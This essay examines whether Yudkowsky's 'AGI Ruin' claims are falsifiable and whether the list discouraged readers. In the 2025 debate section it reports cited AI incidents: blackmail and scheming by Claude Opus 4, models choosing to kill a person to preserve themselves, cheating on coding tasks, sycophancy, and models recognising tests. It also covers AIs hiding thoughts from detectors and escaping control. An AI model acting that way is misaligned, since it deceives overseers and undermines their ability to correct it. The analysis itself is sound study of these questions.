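Yudkowsky's resolved forecasts are about what AI can do and who builds it. Most of *AGI Ruin* is about AIs that nobody has built yet, and critics often call his claims about them "unfalsifiable". They use the word for at least three different complaints:

- No observation, now or later, could count against the claim.
- Some observation could settle the claim, but it would come too late for anyone to act on it.
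- The claim may have earlier consequences that people could check, but its author has not said what they are.

Strictly speaking, a claim is unfalsifiable only if no observation could count against it. Yudkowsky's main thesis is falsifiable, because it would be wrong if developers built and used a superintelligence by something like present methods and people were still alive many years later. Nobody could confirm the thesis, though, because no one would survive if it were true.

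Yudkowsky does not say exactly which methods his thesis covers, so if humanity survived, he could say that the methods had changed too much for it to apply. He could remove this ambiguity by saying in advance which changes would be too great for the thesis to apply.

### Where the complaint comes from

In item 43, Yudkowsky says that people in a world that survives respond to a warning about a lethal problem with a plan for solving it or a reason why it should not arise. People in our world, he writes, shrug and say that "we'll have to wait on experimental evidence".

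In item 3, Yudkowsky accepts that people can learn all sorts of things from weaker AIs. He objects to waiting for an experiment whose bad result would kill everyone, which sounds like a refusal to be tested when read alone. Readers who agree with that objection can still want to know which experiments on weaker AIs would change his mind, and he names none.

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano complained that some of Yudkowsky's predictions can't yet be tested. He was discussing item 35's idea that very intelligent AIs could cooperate by reasoning about each other's code. Christiano expected early AIs to be too messy for that, so they would have to judge each other by behaviour, as people do. He saw a pattern in which Yudkowsky identifies something that matters in the long run and then asserts, without argument, that it matters soon. Such predictions "only kick in at some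 later point", so nothing conflicts with them yet. Christiano thought this was part of what made Yudkowsky's record "impossible to assess".

Christiano complained mainly that Yudkowsky had not said what to expect in the meantime. He argued that developers constantly train AIs to do impressive things, so training should weed out any AI that hides its abilities. He concluded that before an AI can develop nanotechnology, people will have seen other AIs do something slightly less impressive. Observers can check his prediction as AI advances.

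### Claims that nobody can test in time

Yudkowsky's claim about the first critical try is conditional, like the claim that a certain mushroom will kill you if you eat it. You can test the mushroom claim on yourself only once, and it may be true even if nobody ever does. Nobody should run the experiment that would settle Yudkowsky's claim either, but that is not a defect in the claim.

A toxicologist can learn a lot about a mushroom without eating it, though. She can look for known poisons or try an extract on living cells. Someone who is sure the mushroom is deadly should be able to predict her results or explain why her tests would miss the poison. Similarly, someone who is sure that advanced AI would be deadly should be able to predict what researchers will find in weaker systems, or explain why those findings would mislead them.

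Yudkowsky's defenders sometimes answer that an outcome can be easier to predict than the steps leading to it. You can predict that a chess program will beat an amateur without being able to predict its moves. An atom with a half-life of one minute may decay at any moment, but it will almost certainly have decayed after an hour. Critics reply that a forecast of an outcome can also give predictions to test beforehand. For example, an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can also say where telescopes will find it next month.

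People trust the prediction about chess because chess programs have won an enormous number of games, and they trust the one about radioactive decay because physicists have measured it many times. An AI far beyond human ability has no such record, so confidence about the outcome has to come from argument or from earlier observations.

Another defence is that the charge applies equally to optimists. If people who think "AI will be fine" and people who think "AI will kill everyone" expect the same observations up to the critical moment, neither group can test its view before then.

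This is correct, but it doesn't help someone who is nearly certain. Each observation multiplies the odds between two theories by the ratio of its probabilities under each. If both theories make every observation equally likely, that ratio is always 1 and the odds never change. Observations then can't move someone from 20 percent to 99 percent, so a person at 99 percent must have got there by argument alone. Being untestable for now is no reason to think a claim false, but it is a reason to expect a stronger argument from anyone who is nearly certain either way.

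### Is the argument logical or empirical?

Yudkowsky had already defended himself on this point in 2021, after Richard Ngo asked what his theory of consequentialism predicted. Consequentialism here means choosing actions by working out which ones lead to a desired outcome, not the moral theory of that name. Yudkowsky thought every workable pivotal act required this kind of search through possible futures.

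In the exchange, which MIRI reproduced in the last published log, Yudkowsky told Ngo that Ngo was treating two kinds of idea as one. Newton's theory of gravity is an empirical theory, and it helped astronomers predict the existence of Neptune. Probability theory is what Yudkowsky calls a validity, a piece of logic that people use to organise what they observe, so it would be odd to distrust it because it hadn't predicted a planet. Similarly, it makes more sense to ask how we know that planets move as a particular calculation describes than to ask Newton for proof that calculus was powerful. For AI, Yudkowsky thought people should ask how we know that a real system will come close to the abstraction.

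Ngo answered that he first had to know whether the abstraction made sense, because it was in Yudkowsky's head rather than his own. He compared it to George Soros's theory of reflexivity, about how investors' beliefs and market prices influence each other. If Soros told him that the theory predicted some event, he would have no way to judge whether it did. Ngo thought a full explanation would be best, but since that was hard to give, he asked for impressive advance predictions, which would help him distinguish precise concepts from "evocative metaphors". He accepted that calculus needs no such test, because its use in mechanics is so clearly defined.

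Yudkowsky is right that experiments can't refute logic. But a valid argument shows something about an AI only if its premises are true of that AI, and whether they are is an empirical matter, as his own question about real systems implies.

One example comes from a discussion between Ngo and Yudkowsky about fast gains in capability. Yudkowsky's older writing had focused on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own design, then uses the better design to improve itself again. Deep learning produced powerful AI first, in a more boring way, when developers used thousands of specialised chips for training. Yudkowsky said he had made a correct argument about the wrong subject matter, and that it still applied to any sufficiently smart AI that escaped control. Ngo replied that the argument was incorrect because it implicitly assumed that nothing else would make it much less relevant.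 Yudkowsky answered "Sure" and added that people should learn to say such things out loud.

Several items in the list have a premise that people can investigate empirically. In item 23, the claim that an AI pursuing a goal has a reason to avoid being switched off is close to a point of logic. But Yudkowsky also assumes that the first powerful AIs will pursue goals that single-mindedly, which some of DeepMind's respondents disputed. People can investigate this assumption by studying the AIs that developers build.

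Yudkowsky thought that evidence could count against his view. He told Ngo that "there is something forbidden in my model that is not forbidden in yours", and such a model would be wrong if the forbidden thing happened. But when Ngo asked whether successful predictions in economics supported expected utility theory, the mathematics behind Yudkowsky's account of rational choice, Yudkowsky said that the Apollo space programme was much deeper evidence, which was again an explanation of something that had already happened.

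When Rohin Shah summarised the debate for a newsletter, he called one line of reasoning Yudkowsky's "main argument". Yudkowsky asked people not to do that unless he had used the description himself. Shah then asked whether refuting the argument would change Yudkowsky's overall view a great deal, or hardly at all because it was one of several nearly independent reasons for pessimism. Critics of the list likewise can't tell how much refuting one item would matter, because Yudkowsky does not explain how the items depend on each other.

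### The charge returns in 2025

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, November 2025) repeated the complaint, this time about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The three critics wanted a theory with testable consequences for systems that come before superintelligence, and called a theory of deep learning with no such consequences "functionally unfalsifiable". They said it would be unreasonable to demand evidence from an unfriendly superintelligence itself.

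The three founded Mechanize, a company whose long-term goal is to automate all valuable work, so they have an interest in the answer. Much of the EA Forum discussion was about whether money had biased them or MIRI, but such bias doesn't affect whether anyone can test the book's claims.

In an online supplement to the book, Yudkowsky and Soares list six examples of AIs behaving badly:

- Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model, resorted to blackmail and scheming.
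- Several models chose to kill a person to preserve themselves, in a hypothetical scenario that Anthropic had constructed.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks.
- Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT became extremely sycophantic after an update.
- Chatbots drove some users to delusion, psychosis and suicide.

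Yudkowsky and Soares say this behaviour is exactly what one would expect if AIs have "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues reply that every item on the list, starting with Hitler, is recognisably human, and that such behaviour is rare.

S.K., in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, defended the book almost paragraph by paragraph. He cited a version of ChatGPT that adopted a persona obsessed with spirals, an obsession that is hard to call a human drive. He also pointed out that nobody had tricked Grok into its outburst. An employee had apparently just told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. He added that even if AIs did have human drives, keeping them safe might be no easier than keeping the Germans from embracing Nazism.

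Neither side had said beforehand which behaviour would count as alien and which as human. Language models learn from human writing, so almost anything they do will resemble something people do, but almost any strange failure can also pass for alien. The six examples are therefore a poor test of which theory is right. They are better evidence for the weaker claim that developers do not fully control what they train.

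The two sides also disagree about whether an AI's good behaviour is evidence of good motives. Yudkowsky and Soares think it is weak evidence, because developers trained the AI repeatedly until it acted that way. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could say the same of a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. She might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence. The comparison is imperfect, since nobody trained the coworker until she brought cookies. But the critics are right to ask whether good behaviour can ever count against the theory if bad behaviour counts for it.

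Suppose examples like these six are 95 percent likely in a given year if AIs have alien drives, and 50 percent likely if they do not. Seeing them then multiplies the odds of alien drives by 1.9, while a year without them would divide the odds by ten. A single friendly conversation may be about equally likely either way, so it counts for almost nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares can consistently cite the misbehaviour and discount everyday friendliness, but only if they accept that several years without such examples would have counted heavily against alien drives. One LessWrong reader was fairly sure that they would not have changed their minds.

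Barnett and colleagues' argument is also inconsistent. They write that the theory most naturally predicts we would catch AIs plotting to kill everyone, and that we rarely, if ever, do. If that is right, the theory has failed a test, so it is falsifiable. Their complaint makes more sense as a criticism of Yudkowsky and Soares's conduct. They say the two men did not foresee today's language models, or how easily developers would get them to behave in a friendly way, and then argued that their view had always been compatible with both.

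S.K. explained the absence of plots by arguing that no existing model could take over or survive without people, so a model with that goal would gain nothing by trying. S.K. added that leading models probably recognize when they are being tested. This may well be true, but it means the prediction of such plots can't be checked until an AI could win, which is too late.

Barnett and colleagues don't think it has to be too late. They expect a long middle period in which AIs can resist control in some circumstances but can't take over the world. They compare such AIs to Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but can't wipe out humanity. During that period people could observe and fix problems, as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5 by releasing models and patching what went wrong.

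S.K. replied with *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast in which a company improves its AI step by step and doesn't notice when it stops being safe, because researchers can no longer read its reasoning. The story isn't evidence, but it suggests something to watch for. S.K. notes that *AI 2027* concedes misalignment would be much easier to notice if the first AIs to automate AI research still reasoned mostly in honest English. People will be able to check whether those AIs do before any AI can take over.

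One commenter on the EA Forum copy of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* defended arguments from logic. The commenter wrote that if a future system would by its nature create certain risks, it is silly to answer that there is no empirical evidence. The commenter also complained that when researchers produce the dangerous behaviour in an experiment, sceptics dismiss the setting as artificial. This complaint is fair, and sceptics could address it by saying in advance which experiment they would accept.

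Another commenter thought alien drives were a distraction, since a single superintelligent human with selfish goals would also be dangerous. Someone replied that this was a different argument from the one in the book. It may be a better one, but people who adopt it after losing the argument about alien drives should acknowledge the change, or no observation will ever seem to count against their position.

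### Four items put to the test

Item 13, on problems that appear late, is hard to test mostly because of timing. However many problems researchers find in weak AIs, they can't show that no others will appear later. Yudkowsky's own example, an AI that deceives its programmers, is easier to test because researchers can look for deception in weak systems.

By 2025 researchers had found scheming in Claude Opus 4, a model far too weak to take over the world. This counts against the claim that deception will stay hidden until it is too late to study. It is much weaker evidence about the other alignment problems, and if deception appears about midway through them, as Yudkowsky guesses, about half have yet to appear.

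In item 32, Yudkowsky doubts that a powerful system could be trained only to imitate human words. Someone could test this by training a model that way and seeing how much it could do. But he makes an exception for a system powerful enough to contain "inner intelligences figuring out the humans". Any success might fall under that exception, so this part of the claim is close to immune to evidence until people can tell what is going on inside such a model.

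Yudkowsky came closer to a testable statement in a 2021 discussion with Ngo about GPT-3. He granted that GPT-3 was some evidence for a rival view, but it did not convince him that the same design would match people if developers scaled it up to 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), about 1,700 times as many as GPT-3 had. A year later, Christiano put the chance that imitating human thought would be competitive at roughly 50%, which he thought was higher than before because of progress in language models.

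The leading systems of 2025 and 2026 are much more capable than GPT-3, which supports Christiano's view. But they are not a clean test of it, because developers train them first to imitate human text and then to succeed at tasks.

Item 38, which says that the AI safety field produces noise, is hard to test, mainly because Yudkowsky does not say what real progress would look like. He also says that the field could not recognise progress, so anyone can answer a reported success by saying that the researchers are fooling themselves. A good test would be whether a safety method developed on one model fixes a fault in a much stronger one, with people outside the field checking the result.

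The evidence from 2025 is mixed. Anthropic's researchers built the scenario in which models chose to kill someone, and Yudkowsky and Soares cite the result as support for their case, so they presumably don't consider it noise. S.K. also cites Tim Hua's comparison of how often different chatbots induced psychosis, which found that the Chinese model Kimi K2 did so least. But these researchers were detecting faults, while item 38 is about solving the lethal problems. Barnett and colleagues themselves credit the improvement up to GPT-5 to repeated patching, and say that OpenAI did not discover any key solution to alignment.

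Item 42, which says there is no plan, is the easiest of the four to test if taken literally, because a single written, public plan would refute it. But Yudkowsky makes himself the judge of whether a plan counts. He had a reason for being strict, which was his argument in the 2021 logs that optimists keep their proposals abstract so that the proposals never have to be powerful and safe at once. In his account, they imagine a helpful AI handing over recipes for nanotechnology when asked how powerful it would be, but giving a mathematician a hint when asked how safe it would be.

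Christiano did not think that surviving worlds have the sort of plan Yudkowsky wanted, but he agreed that no current plan was likely to work without a lot of revision. Since then, people have published more detailed proposals. In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares call for international coordination to keep anyone from building a superintelligence until alignment is solved. *AI 2027* has an alternative ending in which developers slow down and survive, although it acknowledges making optimistic technical assumptions. So it is no longer literally true that there is no plan, but S.K., defending Yudkowsky and Soares's book, still says that humanity has no known way to align a superintelligence.

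### How much of the list can anyone test?

The same questions give different answers for other parts of the list:

| When people can test it | Items | What would count |
|---|---|---|
| Now, if taken literally | 7, 25, 27, 42 | A weak AI's task that would keep the world safe; a reliable way to read an AI's intentions; an experiment in training against a detector of bad thoughts; a written plan |
| Now, but only in part | 13, 16, 23, 32, 38 | Results from weaker AIs, which may not hold for stronger ones |
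| Only when it may be too late | 2, 14, 34 | The behaviour of an AI that really could defeat everyone |
| Never | Parts of 41, 42 and 43 | Nothing that anyone could observe |

Researchers can test some of the list's claims early. For item 27, that training an AI against a detector of bad thoughts partly teaches it to hide them, they can train a small model this way and compare what the detector finds with what the model does. Item 14 is among the hardest to test early, because it depends on an AI having a real chance to get rid of its programmers, which researchers can only imitate.

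The list's untestable claims are about people. Item 41 requires the ability to write the list unprompted, but now that it is public, nobody can find out who else would have done so. In items 42 and 43, Yudkowsky compares our world with ones that survive, but we can observe only our own. The closest evidence would be how people got through earlier dangers, such as the Cold War nuclear standoff, and he discusses none of them.

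## Did the list dishearten or silence its readers?

Many readers of the list worked on alignment or hoped to, and Section C is about how badly people in that field were doing. Some readers wrote that the list had made them or others reluctant to speak, and some wrote that they had lost hope. Either effect can occur without the other. For example, an optimist may keep quiet for fear of looking foolish.

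### "Why privately?!"

A mathematics graduate student wrote down his objections when the list came out but did not publish them, and later found eleven of them in Christiano's reply. When he mentioned this under Christiano's post, Yudkowsky asked "Why privately?!" and wondered whether people had been afraid to disagree until Christiano did. Yudkowsky thought something similar had held pessimists back, which would explain why the tone of the debate changed so fast once he said openly that everybody was dead. If optimists were holding back too, he wrote, they needed to start talking, especially if they thought they had solutions.

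A user called concernedcitizen64 replied that Yudkowsky was overlooking his own position as one of the most respected people on the site. He had written a long, angry post telling others that they could not do original work and that their efforts were at best a distraction. According to the user, people therefore stop proposing plans because they don't want to add to the "noise" or have him think they are stupid. The user thought most people would conclude that even if they believed they had a solution, "they should just shut up because they're not you", and that only established figures such as Christiano might not react this way.

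Item 41 gives some support to this reading. In it, Yudkowsky says that finding flaws in the list takes the same ability as writing it. Readers who accept this, and who know they could not have written the list, have to conclude that their objections are probably worthless.

Another user agreed that people reacted this way but recommended ignoring status. When this user noticed the "status-calculators" in their brain starting up, they set those thoughts aside and treated Yudkowsky as a source of claims, some of them true. They saw "Everyone's ideas are awful" as another claim to check. Their goal was to solve the problem, not to earn his respect.

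A third user called the advice to ignore status "a failure at world modelling", because people do care about status and anyone who wants to succeed has to plan for the people who exist. This user wrote that an argument against Yudkowsky or any other famous LessWrong user had to be much better to get a hearing, so people who disagreed posted less of what they thought. The user who had given the advice then explained that it was only meant to help readers think for themselves and would not repair the site's incentives. That user blamed the incentives partly on Yudkowsky's "condescension and rudeness" and partly on people who started by assuming he had to be right.

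The advice is good for a reader who already feels intimidated, but less useful to a writer who wants criticism, because he will hear only from the readers who manage to follow it.

Yudkowsky found it inconsistent for someone to feel so cowed and still write out a list of disagreements with him. He suspected that such a person also feared how other people would react. One user answered that this is what happens when a community leader "establishes a norm of condescending to inquirers". This user, a layperson, had thought about Yudkowsky's view of the world "to the detriment of my mental health" but would never post their questions about it on LessWrong. They expected that even if Yudkowsky didn't dismiss them, somebody who had learned from his example would. They also thought the site had become noticeably more hostile since "Death With Dignity". Another user accepted that Yudkowsky could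 never eliminate the pushback, but thought he could do a lot to reduce people's fear of it.

At least one participant found Yudkowsky's bluntness encouraging and would have gone to him first for an opinion on a career plan. Because Yudkowsky was so obviously not trying to look professional or impressive, this person trusted him to recognise a good idea even if it came from someone unknown.

### What kept the student quiet

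The student took the question literally and tried to give his true reasons, including those that did not flatter him. He ranked them by importance:

1. Turning his notes into a proper post would have taken a lot of effort.
2. He was moving into alignment research and had no name in it, so he worried that people would dismiss him as a self-impressed newcomer.
3. He expected, correctly, that someone better established would write a better rebuttal.
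4. He was generally anxious about posting his thoughts.
5. He thought the list was somewhere between unhelpful and harmful, and was angry enough about it that he feared his reply would show it.
6. He was about to teach a course on decision theory at Harvard and had thought of inviting Yudkowsky to give a guest lecture, which would be awkward after an angry post. He gave this reason about one percent of the weight.

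The morning after the list came out, a friend asked one reader how he was. The reader said he wished he had a mood ring with a colour for "mad at Eliezer Yudkowsky".

The effort involved and the hope that someone else will do the job better discourage people from writing almost anything long. A newcomer's worries about reputation also existed before June 2022, though a post about the low quality of newcomers' work is unlikely to have eased them. Of this reader's reasons, only his anger came directly from the manner of the list, and he ranked it fifth. Yudkowsky's tone therefore contributed in this case but was probably not the main cause.

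Another commenter reached a similar view from their own experience. They had written many thoughts on alignment over the years but hadn't published them because they saw themselves as still learning. They guessed that "all the usual reasons people don't publish their thoughts" mattered more than fear of contradicting someone famous, and they thought LessWrong was fairly good at showing that it valued careful criticism. But they agreed with concernedcitizen64 that when a leader says most work in the field is worthless, people become less confident that they have anything to contribute.

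It is hard to measure how many people the list silenced, because those who kept quiet left no comments to count. The hundreds of comments under the list, many of them critical, show that it did not end the argument. Christiano's high score shows that readers would reward disagreement, but he was the kind of person concernedcitizen64 had made an exception for.

Disagreement from people without his standing is better evidence. Lawsen published his item-by-item reactions that August, written as quickly as he would write tweets. He expected them to be useful mostly for encouraging others to try the same. His post got 27 points and no comments, so nobody attacked or answered him there. The student had also noticed plenty of LessWrong posts by people with a shallow understanding of alignment, and thought that very public debates like this one attracted more of them. If he was right, the list may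 have kept some careful newcomers quiet while encouraging less careful ones to post.

Critics can also lose interest if they expect no real answer. In a later discussion, Yudkowsky's response to a long, detailed set of objections included the words "This is kinda long." A reader asked him why people should not conclude that he would brush them off no matter how much work they did. Someone else replied that the complaint would be fair if Yudkowsky had never properly engaged with his critics. His exchanges with Ngo and Christiano support that reply, since they ran to many thousands of words, although he already knew both men well.

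One participant in the "Why privately?!" exchange cited a book on avoiding disasters. According to the book, telling subordinates that criticism is welcome often isn't enough. Leaders should also admit their own mistakes, accept that some criticism will be poor, and schedule regular talks so that nobody has to take the initiative. The book advises against anonymous surveys because they imply that speaking openly is unsafe. The participant thought effective altruism might need them anyway, because people there had good reason to fear retaliation.

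### Threads for basic questions and unfinished ideas

Two days after the list came out, Aryeh Englander opened the *AGI Safety FAQ / all-dumb-questions-allowed thread* on LessWrong. He had wanted to ask several questions while reading the list but noticed that he was reluctant to, and he gave four reasons. He disliked conflict and did not want "Eliezer or someone else yelling at me". Strong personalities intimidated him, and he counted Yudkowsky's as one. He didn't want to look uninformed, even where he was. He also felt that people would expect him to do a lot of research before asking, and he didn't have time for that.

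He wrote the rules to remove each of these obstacles. People could ask without having any background or looking for an answer first. They could also ask questions they had heard from others, so no one could tell whether a basic question was the asker's own. Those who answered were not to insult or berate anyone, and readers were to avoid downvoting questions, even when they suspected trolling.

The first questioner in the thread seriously challenged Yudkowsky's picture of AI by asking why people assume that an AGI will be a utility maximizer, a system that always picks whatever scores highest by some fixed measure of value. Humans are intelligent but do not fit that description well, and neither do organisations. Some commenters replied that an AI would do better at any goal by turning itself into a maximizer. Others doubted that this was even meaningful for something like a country, and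 one pointed out that a program trained by an optimizer need not be an optimizer when people use it. Another questioner, a machine learning engineer in their late thirties with children to support, asked how to help without restarting their career. An employee of a careers organisation suggested places to get advice.

One user in the thread borrowed a joke from the list, predicting that even if somebody built a harmless AI, a person at FAIR, Facebook's AI laboratory, would eventually make one that pursued the company's share price. Another user objected to using FAIR "as a symbol of villainy". This user wrote that its researchers were real, well-meaning people, some of whom still respected the alignment community, and that the community needed to be able to reach them. Yudkowsky's own jokes about the laboratory might therefore also have discouraged people outside LessWrong, though none of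 them described the list's effect on them in the thread.

Englander's *Half-baked AI Safety ideas thread* followed on 23 June and grew out of the "Why privately?!" exchange. Zvi Mowshowitz had suggested a place for potentially dumb solutions, to match the one for questions. The user who recommended ignoring status disliked that label, arguing that calling honest thinking dumb means not taking your own reasoning seriously. Another user defended it, arguing that people who already suspect their ideas are rubbish will discard them unless they are given an obvious place to put them. Englander settled on "half-baked". His main obstacle this time was not having enough time to develop ideas, though he also didn't want to spam the site.

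The thread soon had 63 comments. One commenter proposed a "wireheading trap", an action that is very hard for a weak AI, easy for a dangerous one, and so rewarding that the AI would do it and then stop. The commenter's example was carving an insult into Mount Everest in letters ten metres high. The commenter listed two problems with the idea, and others added suggestions and more problems, including that the AI might kill anyone who could later erase the letters. Another commenter proposed aligning an AI with a cat's wishes as practice.

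Both threads show that some people wanted to speak but had been holding back, and that a few explicit rules were enough to get them talking. They are weaker evidence about the list in particular, since Englander's worries about conflict and research would apply on many technical forums. The later series *All AGI Safety questions welcome (especially basic ones)* repeated the format about once a month, for the general reason that beginners find it intimidating to ask questions.

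### Who lost hope, and who did not

The most cited report of low spirits is secondhand. A reader thanked Christiano for putting the risk of losing control at about 20 percent, saying that hearing it made them feel much better and might help others too. The reader had talked to "multiple people who were pretty down" after Yudkowsky's last few posts. Those posts included "Death With Dignity", which had given the same message two months earlier, so we can't tell how much of the effect was due to the list. The reader's relief does suggest that the numbers mattered. Someone who has heard only a probability of "roughly 1" may find 20 percent reassuring, although it is still frightening for a catastrophe of this size.

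Another reader said the trouble was that Yudkowsky's recent posts were "actively insulting to the reader", not that they were pessimistic, and that an editor could have taken the insults out. If that is right, the despair and the silence have partly different causes. The risk estimate would distress people however gently he put it, while remarks about their incompetence would mainly discourage them from replying.

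Some people said his harshness had moved them to act. One commenter told Yudkowsky that they had made different life decisions because he took off "the Mr. Nice guy gloves", and that they were glad he had tried it, even if it did not work in general. Another described several turning points, beginning with Yudkowsky's novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, which made them feel that he was angrily pointing at them and calling their belief in their own intelligence a delusion. They then read his essays and pledged part of their income to charity. "Death With Dignity" later terrified them, but they told the story to defend his manner.

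That testimony makes it hard to sort readers into the disheartened and the motivated, because fear can be part of why someone acts. It also concerns other works by Yudkowsky in the same tone, not the list itself. A commenter under Christiano's reply expected the urgency to have both effects, "shaking people awake" and causing panic or despair, and guessed that the net effect was good for now. Christiano answered that he was not sure about the net effect and sympathised with both sides.

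One reader found the list reassuring. They had expected Yudkowsky to write a gloomy, high-quality post and had already allowed for that in their views. When the list contained no new kind of obstacle, they were "seriously relieved" and came away thinking alignment was easier than they had thought before.

This reasoning is valid, though it seems perverse. Suppose that before reading the list you put the risk at 60 percent and see a 50 percent chance of finding a deep new obstacle in it. If finding one would raise your estimate to 70 percent, not finding one has to lower it to 50. Otherwise you could predict which way your estimate would move on average, and you should have moved it already. The argument only works for someone who already knew the field, because a newcomer would find nearly every item new.

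These reports don't show how common each reaction was, because the people who wrote them chose to, and most people who read a post never comment. Suppose 5,000 people read the list. If it seriously upset 1 percent of them, those 50 people would be more than enough to account for every such report in these discussions. If it seriously upset 20 percent, or 1,000 people, the comments might look much the same, since people who feel hopeless may not want to write about it on the site where the post appeared.

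### Surveys of morale

Measuring the effect would require asking the same readers about their morale before and after June 2022. The *2021 EA Mental Health Survey Results* come from the right period and cover 352 responses, in which depression and anxiety were the most common problems. They can't serve as a baseline, because the survey covered effective altruists in general and was designed to learn about the experiences of those who struggle with their mental health. Unlike a 2018 survey, it was not designed to show how common such struggles were.

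A more recent survey includes people working on AI. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, Spencer Greenberg, who runs a website on the psychology of decision-making, described a survey by his team of people working on very important but neglected problems. These included existential risk, factory farming and building the effective altruism community. In 2026 Julian Hazell published figures from it in a post about AI safety workers. About 80 people had responded:

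| Problem | Share reporting it |
|---|---|
| Trouble leaving work behind | 68% |
| Feeling like an impostor | 60% |
| Burnout | 59% |
| Feelings of guilt | 56% |
| Worry or anxiety | 54% |
| Isolation or loneliness | 32% |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% |
| Difficulties with other people | 28% |
| Fear of death | 22% |

The median respondent reported six problems. Just over half said these problems hurt their effectiveness at least moderately, and 45 percent had considered cutting back or leaving. Few seemed to have a clinical disorder. Hazell described the usual complaint as chronic strain in people who could still work but struggled to rest.

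Hopelessness and fear of death are the survey entries closest to what readers of the list described, and they are among the least common. The 80 respondents were not a random sample, and even a random sample of that size would leave a margin of about ten points either way on the 29 percent for hopelessness or depression. People who are struggling may be more likely to answer such a survey. The published figures also don't separate AI safety workers from people who work on animal welfare, and Hazell only assumed that the two groups were similar.

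The figures also don't show that fear of AI caused the strain. One commenter on Hazell's post compared them with studies of young academics, who also work long hours in competitive jobs. In a combined analysis of nine studies covering 15,626 doctoral students, 24 percent had clinically significant symptoms of depression, and in a survey of postdoctoral researchers, 51 percent had considered leaving over their mental health. The commenter thought people in AI safety might find it flattering to blame their distress on the importance of their work. Someone objected that academia is known for poor pay and insecure jobs, while AI safety is comparatively well funded. The commenter replied that many people in AI safety move between fellowships that last a few months, which is even less secure. The comparison is rough because the surveys asked different questions, but it suggests that the strain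 could come from working conditions rather than from essays like Yudkowsky's.

Another commenter suggested that believing the stakes are enormous causes both the anxiety and the hard work, so it would be difficult to reduce one without the other. This fits the accounts of the readers who told Yudkowsky that he had frightened them into changing their lives.

People who have seen the strain up close also give mixed causes. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* describes "a fair amount of burnout" during a residency in 2026. Some participants felt isolated, and others had periods when the rest of their lives was going badly. It also suggests that being surrounded by people in the field made it much harder for some to switch off. Igor Ivanov, a psychotherapist who treats people working on AI safety, writes in *6 non-obvious mental health issues specific to AI safety* that their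 troubles are "not just doomerism" and that many are less obvious. Because his clients had come to him for help, their cases can't show how common these troubles are, but they do show that pessimism about AI is only one source of distress in the field.

Better figures may come from a survey of effective altruists' mental health and productivity. Reason, Inga and Torres Latorre (2026) invited people to take the 15-minute survey in February, in *How Are EAs Really Doing?*, and promised to publish the results. These can show how respondents were doing almost four years after the list. But to connect their mood with Yudkowsky's post, the survey would have to ask whether they had read it and how they had felt before reading it, and their memories of 2022 would be a poor substitute for answers given at the time.

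## What is the case for blunt pessimism?

A sympathetic commenter on the post asked Yudkowsky to change his manner. The commenter was sorry to hear about his health and credited him with building the field of AI safety when worrying about AI sounded crazy. The commenter wrote that most of the post was good, but that it was counterproductive to insult people who might help solve the problem or to demand that they acknowledge he was smarter.

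Yudkowsky answered that he did not know how else to convey how bad things were. He had spent years being politer and less personal, and the result was that people "nod along and go on living their lives". He didn't expect harshness to work either, but thought it was time to try something that had not already failed.

This is a reasonable argument for trying something new. If polite warnings have a poor record, another method may be worth trying even if it will probably fail, as long as it has few downsides. Bluntness had at least one here, since some readers said Yudkowsky's manner made them reluctant to speak.

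His account of the polite years also leaves out the people who were persuaded and acted on it. By 2022 DeepMind had an alignment team, Christiano had founded a research organisation, and newcomers were changing careers to join them. Yudkowsky argues in item 38 that most of their research is useless, but that is a complaint about what people do once they are persuaded, and it isn't clear why ruder persuasion would make their research better.

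### Rudeness as information

Yudkowsky was apologetic about the "rants" in *AGI Ruin*, but Zvi Mowshowitz thought they needed no apology. "The rants contain data", he wrote, because they show Yudkowsky's state of mind and his assessment of the situation, and a version without them would be misleading. He also took the tone as evidence that humanity was failing to face the problem, which he thought was why it got this post instead of a better one. He thought readers should picture a world that really was forcing Yudkowsky to talk like this.

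When a usually calm writer turns angry, readers learn something from his tone that they would not have learned from his words alone. They learn less if he is always angry, or if he has decided that anger is the only way to get them to act. Yudkowsky told the sympathetic reader that he was trying a new approach because the old one had failed, so his tone was at least partly a tactic and is weaker evidence of his state of mind. His anger may also have ordinary causes, such as tiredness and poor health.

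Even if Yudkowsky's anger is entirely sincere, it mainly shows how strongly he believes his conclusion, which readers already know from his estimate of "roughly 1".

Mowshowitz wanted the items better organised, with their dependencies mapped, and thought somebody else should write a second version "without the ranting" for occasions that called for one. He therefore did not think the argument about AI depended on the rants, though he valued them for what they reveal about Yudkowsky and the field.

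A related defence came from the person who would have trusted Yudkowsky with a career plan because he plainly wasn't trying to look professional. They granted that a writer who cared only about results might take more care over appearances, but found Yudkowsky's real aims easier to judge because he didn't.

However, a writer can ignore politeness and still care about status. A less sympathetic reader could see item 41's test for who counts as Yudkowsky's peer as an attempt to claim status. He also risks less by being rude on a site he founded than a newcomer would, so his rudeness is weaker evidence that he doesn't care what people think.

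### Confrontation and forbidden subjects

Another commenter under Yudkowsky's post thought the field had been too gentle. The commenter wrote that AI safety had "long punched below its weight" because its supporters were unwilling to confront people or put even moderate social pressure on those doing things they considered extremely bad. The commenter thought it no coincidence that Yudkowsky was both unusually confrontational and unusually successful, and disagreed with the many people on LessWrong who believe that arguments which make others feel bad will put them off. As counterexamples, the commenter pointed to the site's early days, when Yudkowsky and others campaigned aggressively against religious ideas and achieved many of their goals, and to prominent political movements that use disparaging language.

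These examples are all successes, and judging whether confrontation usually works would also require counting the campaigns that insulted people and failed. Yudkowsky's own career is an ambiguous example, because by his account he spent years being politer, and the field grew during that time.

The argument also applies to only part of the list. The commenter wanted pressure on people whose work is dangerous, which for Yudkowsky means the companies building powerful AI. His jokes about Facebook AI Research are an example of such pressure. But his targets in Section C are mostly people who share his worry and are trying to help, and the argument gives no reason to shame them.

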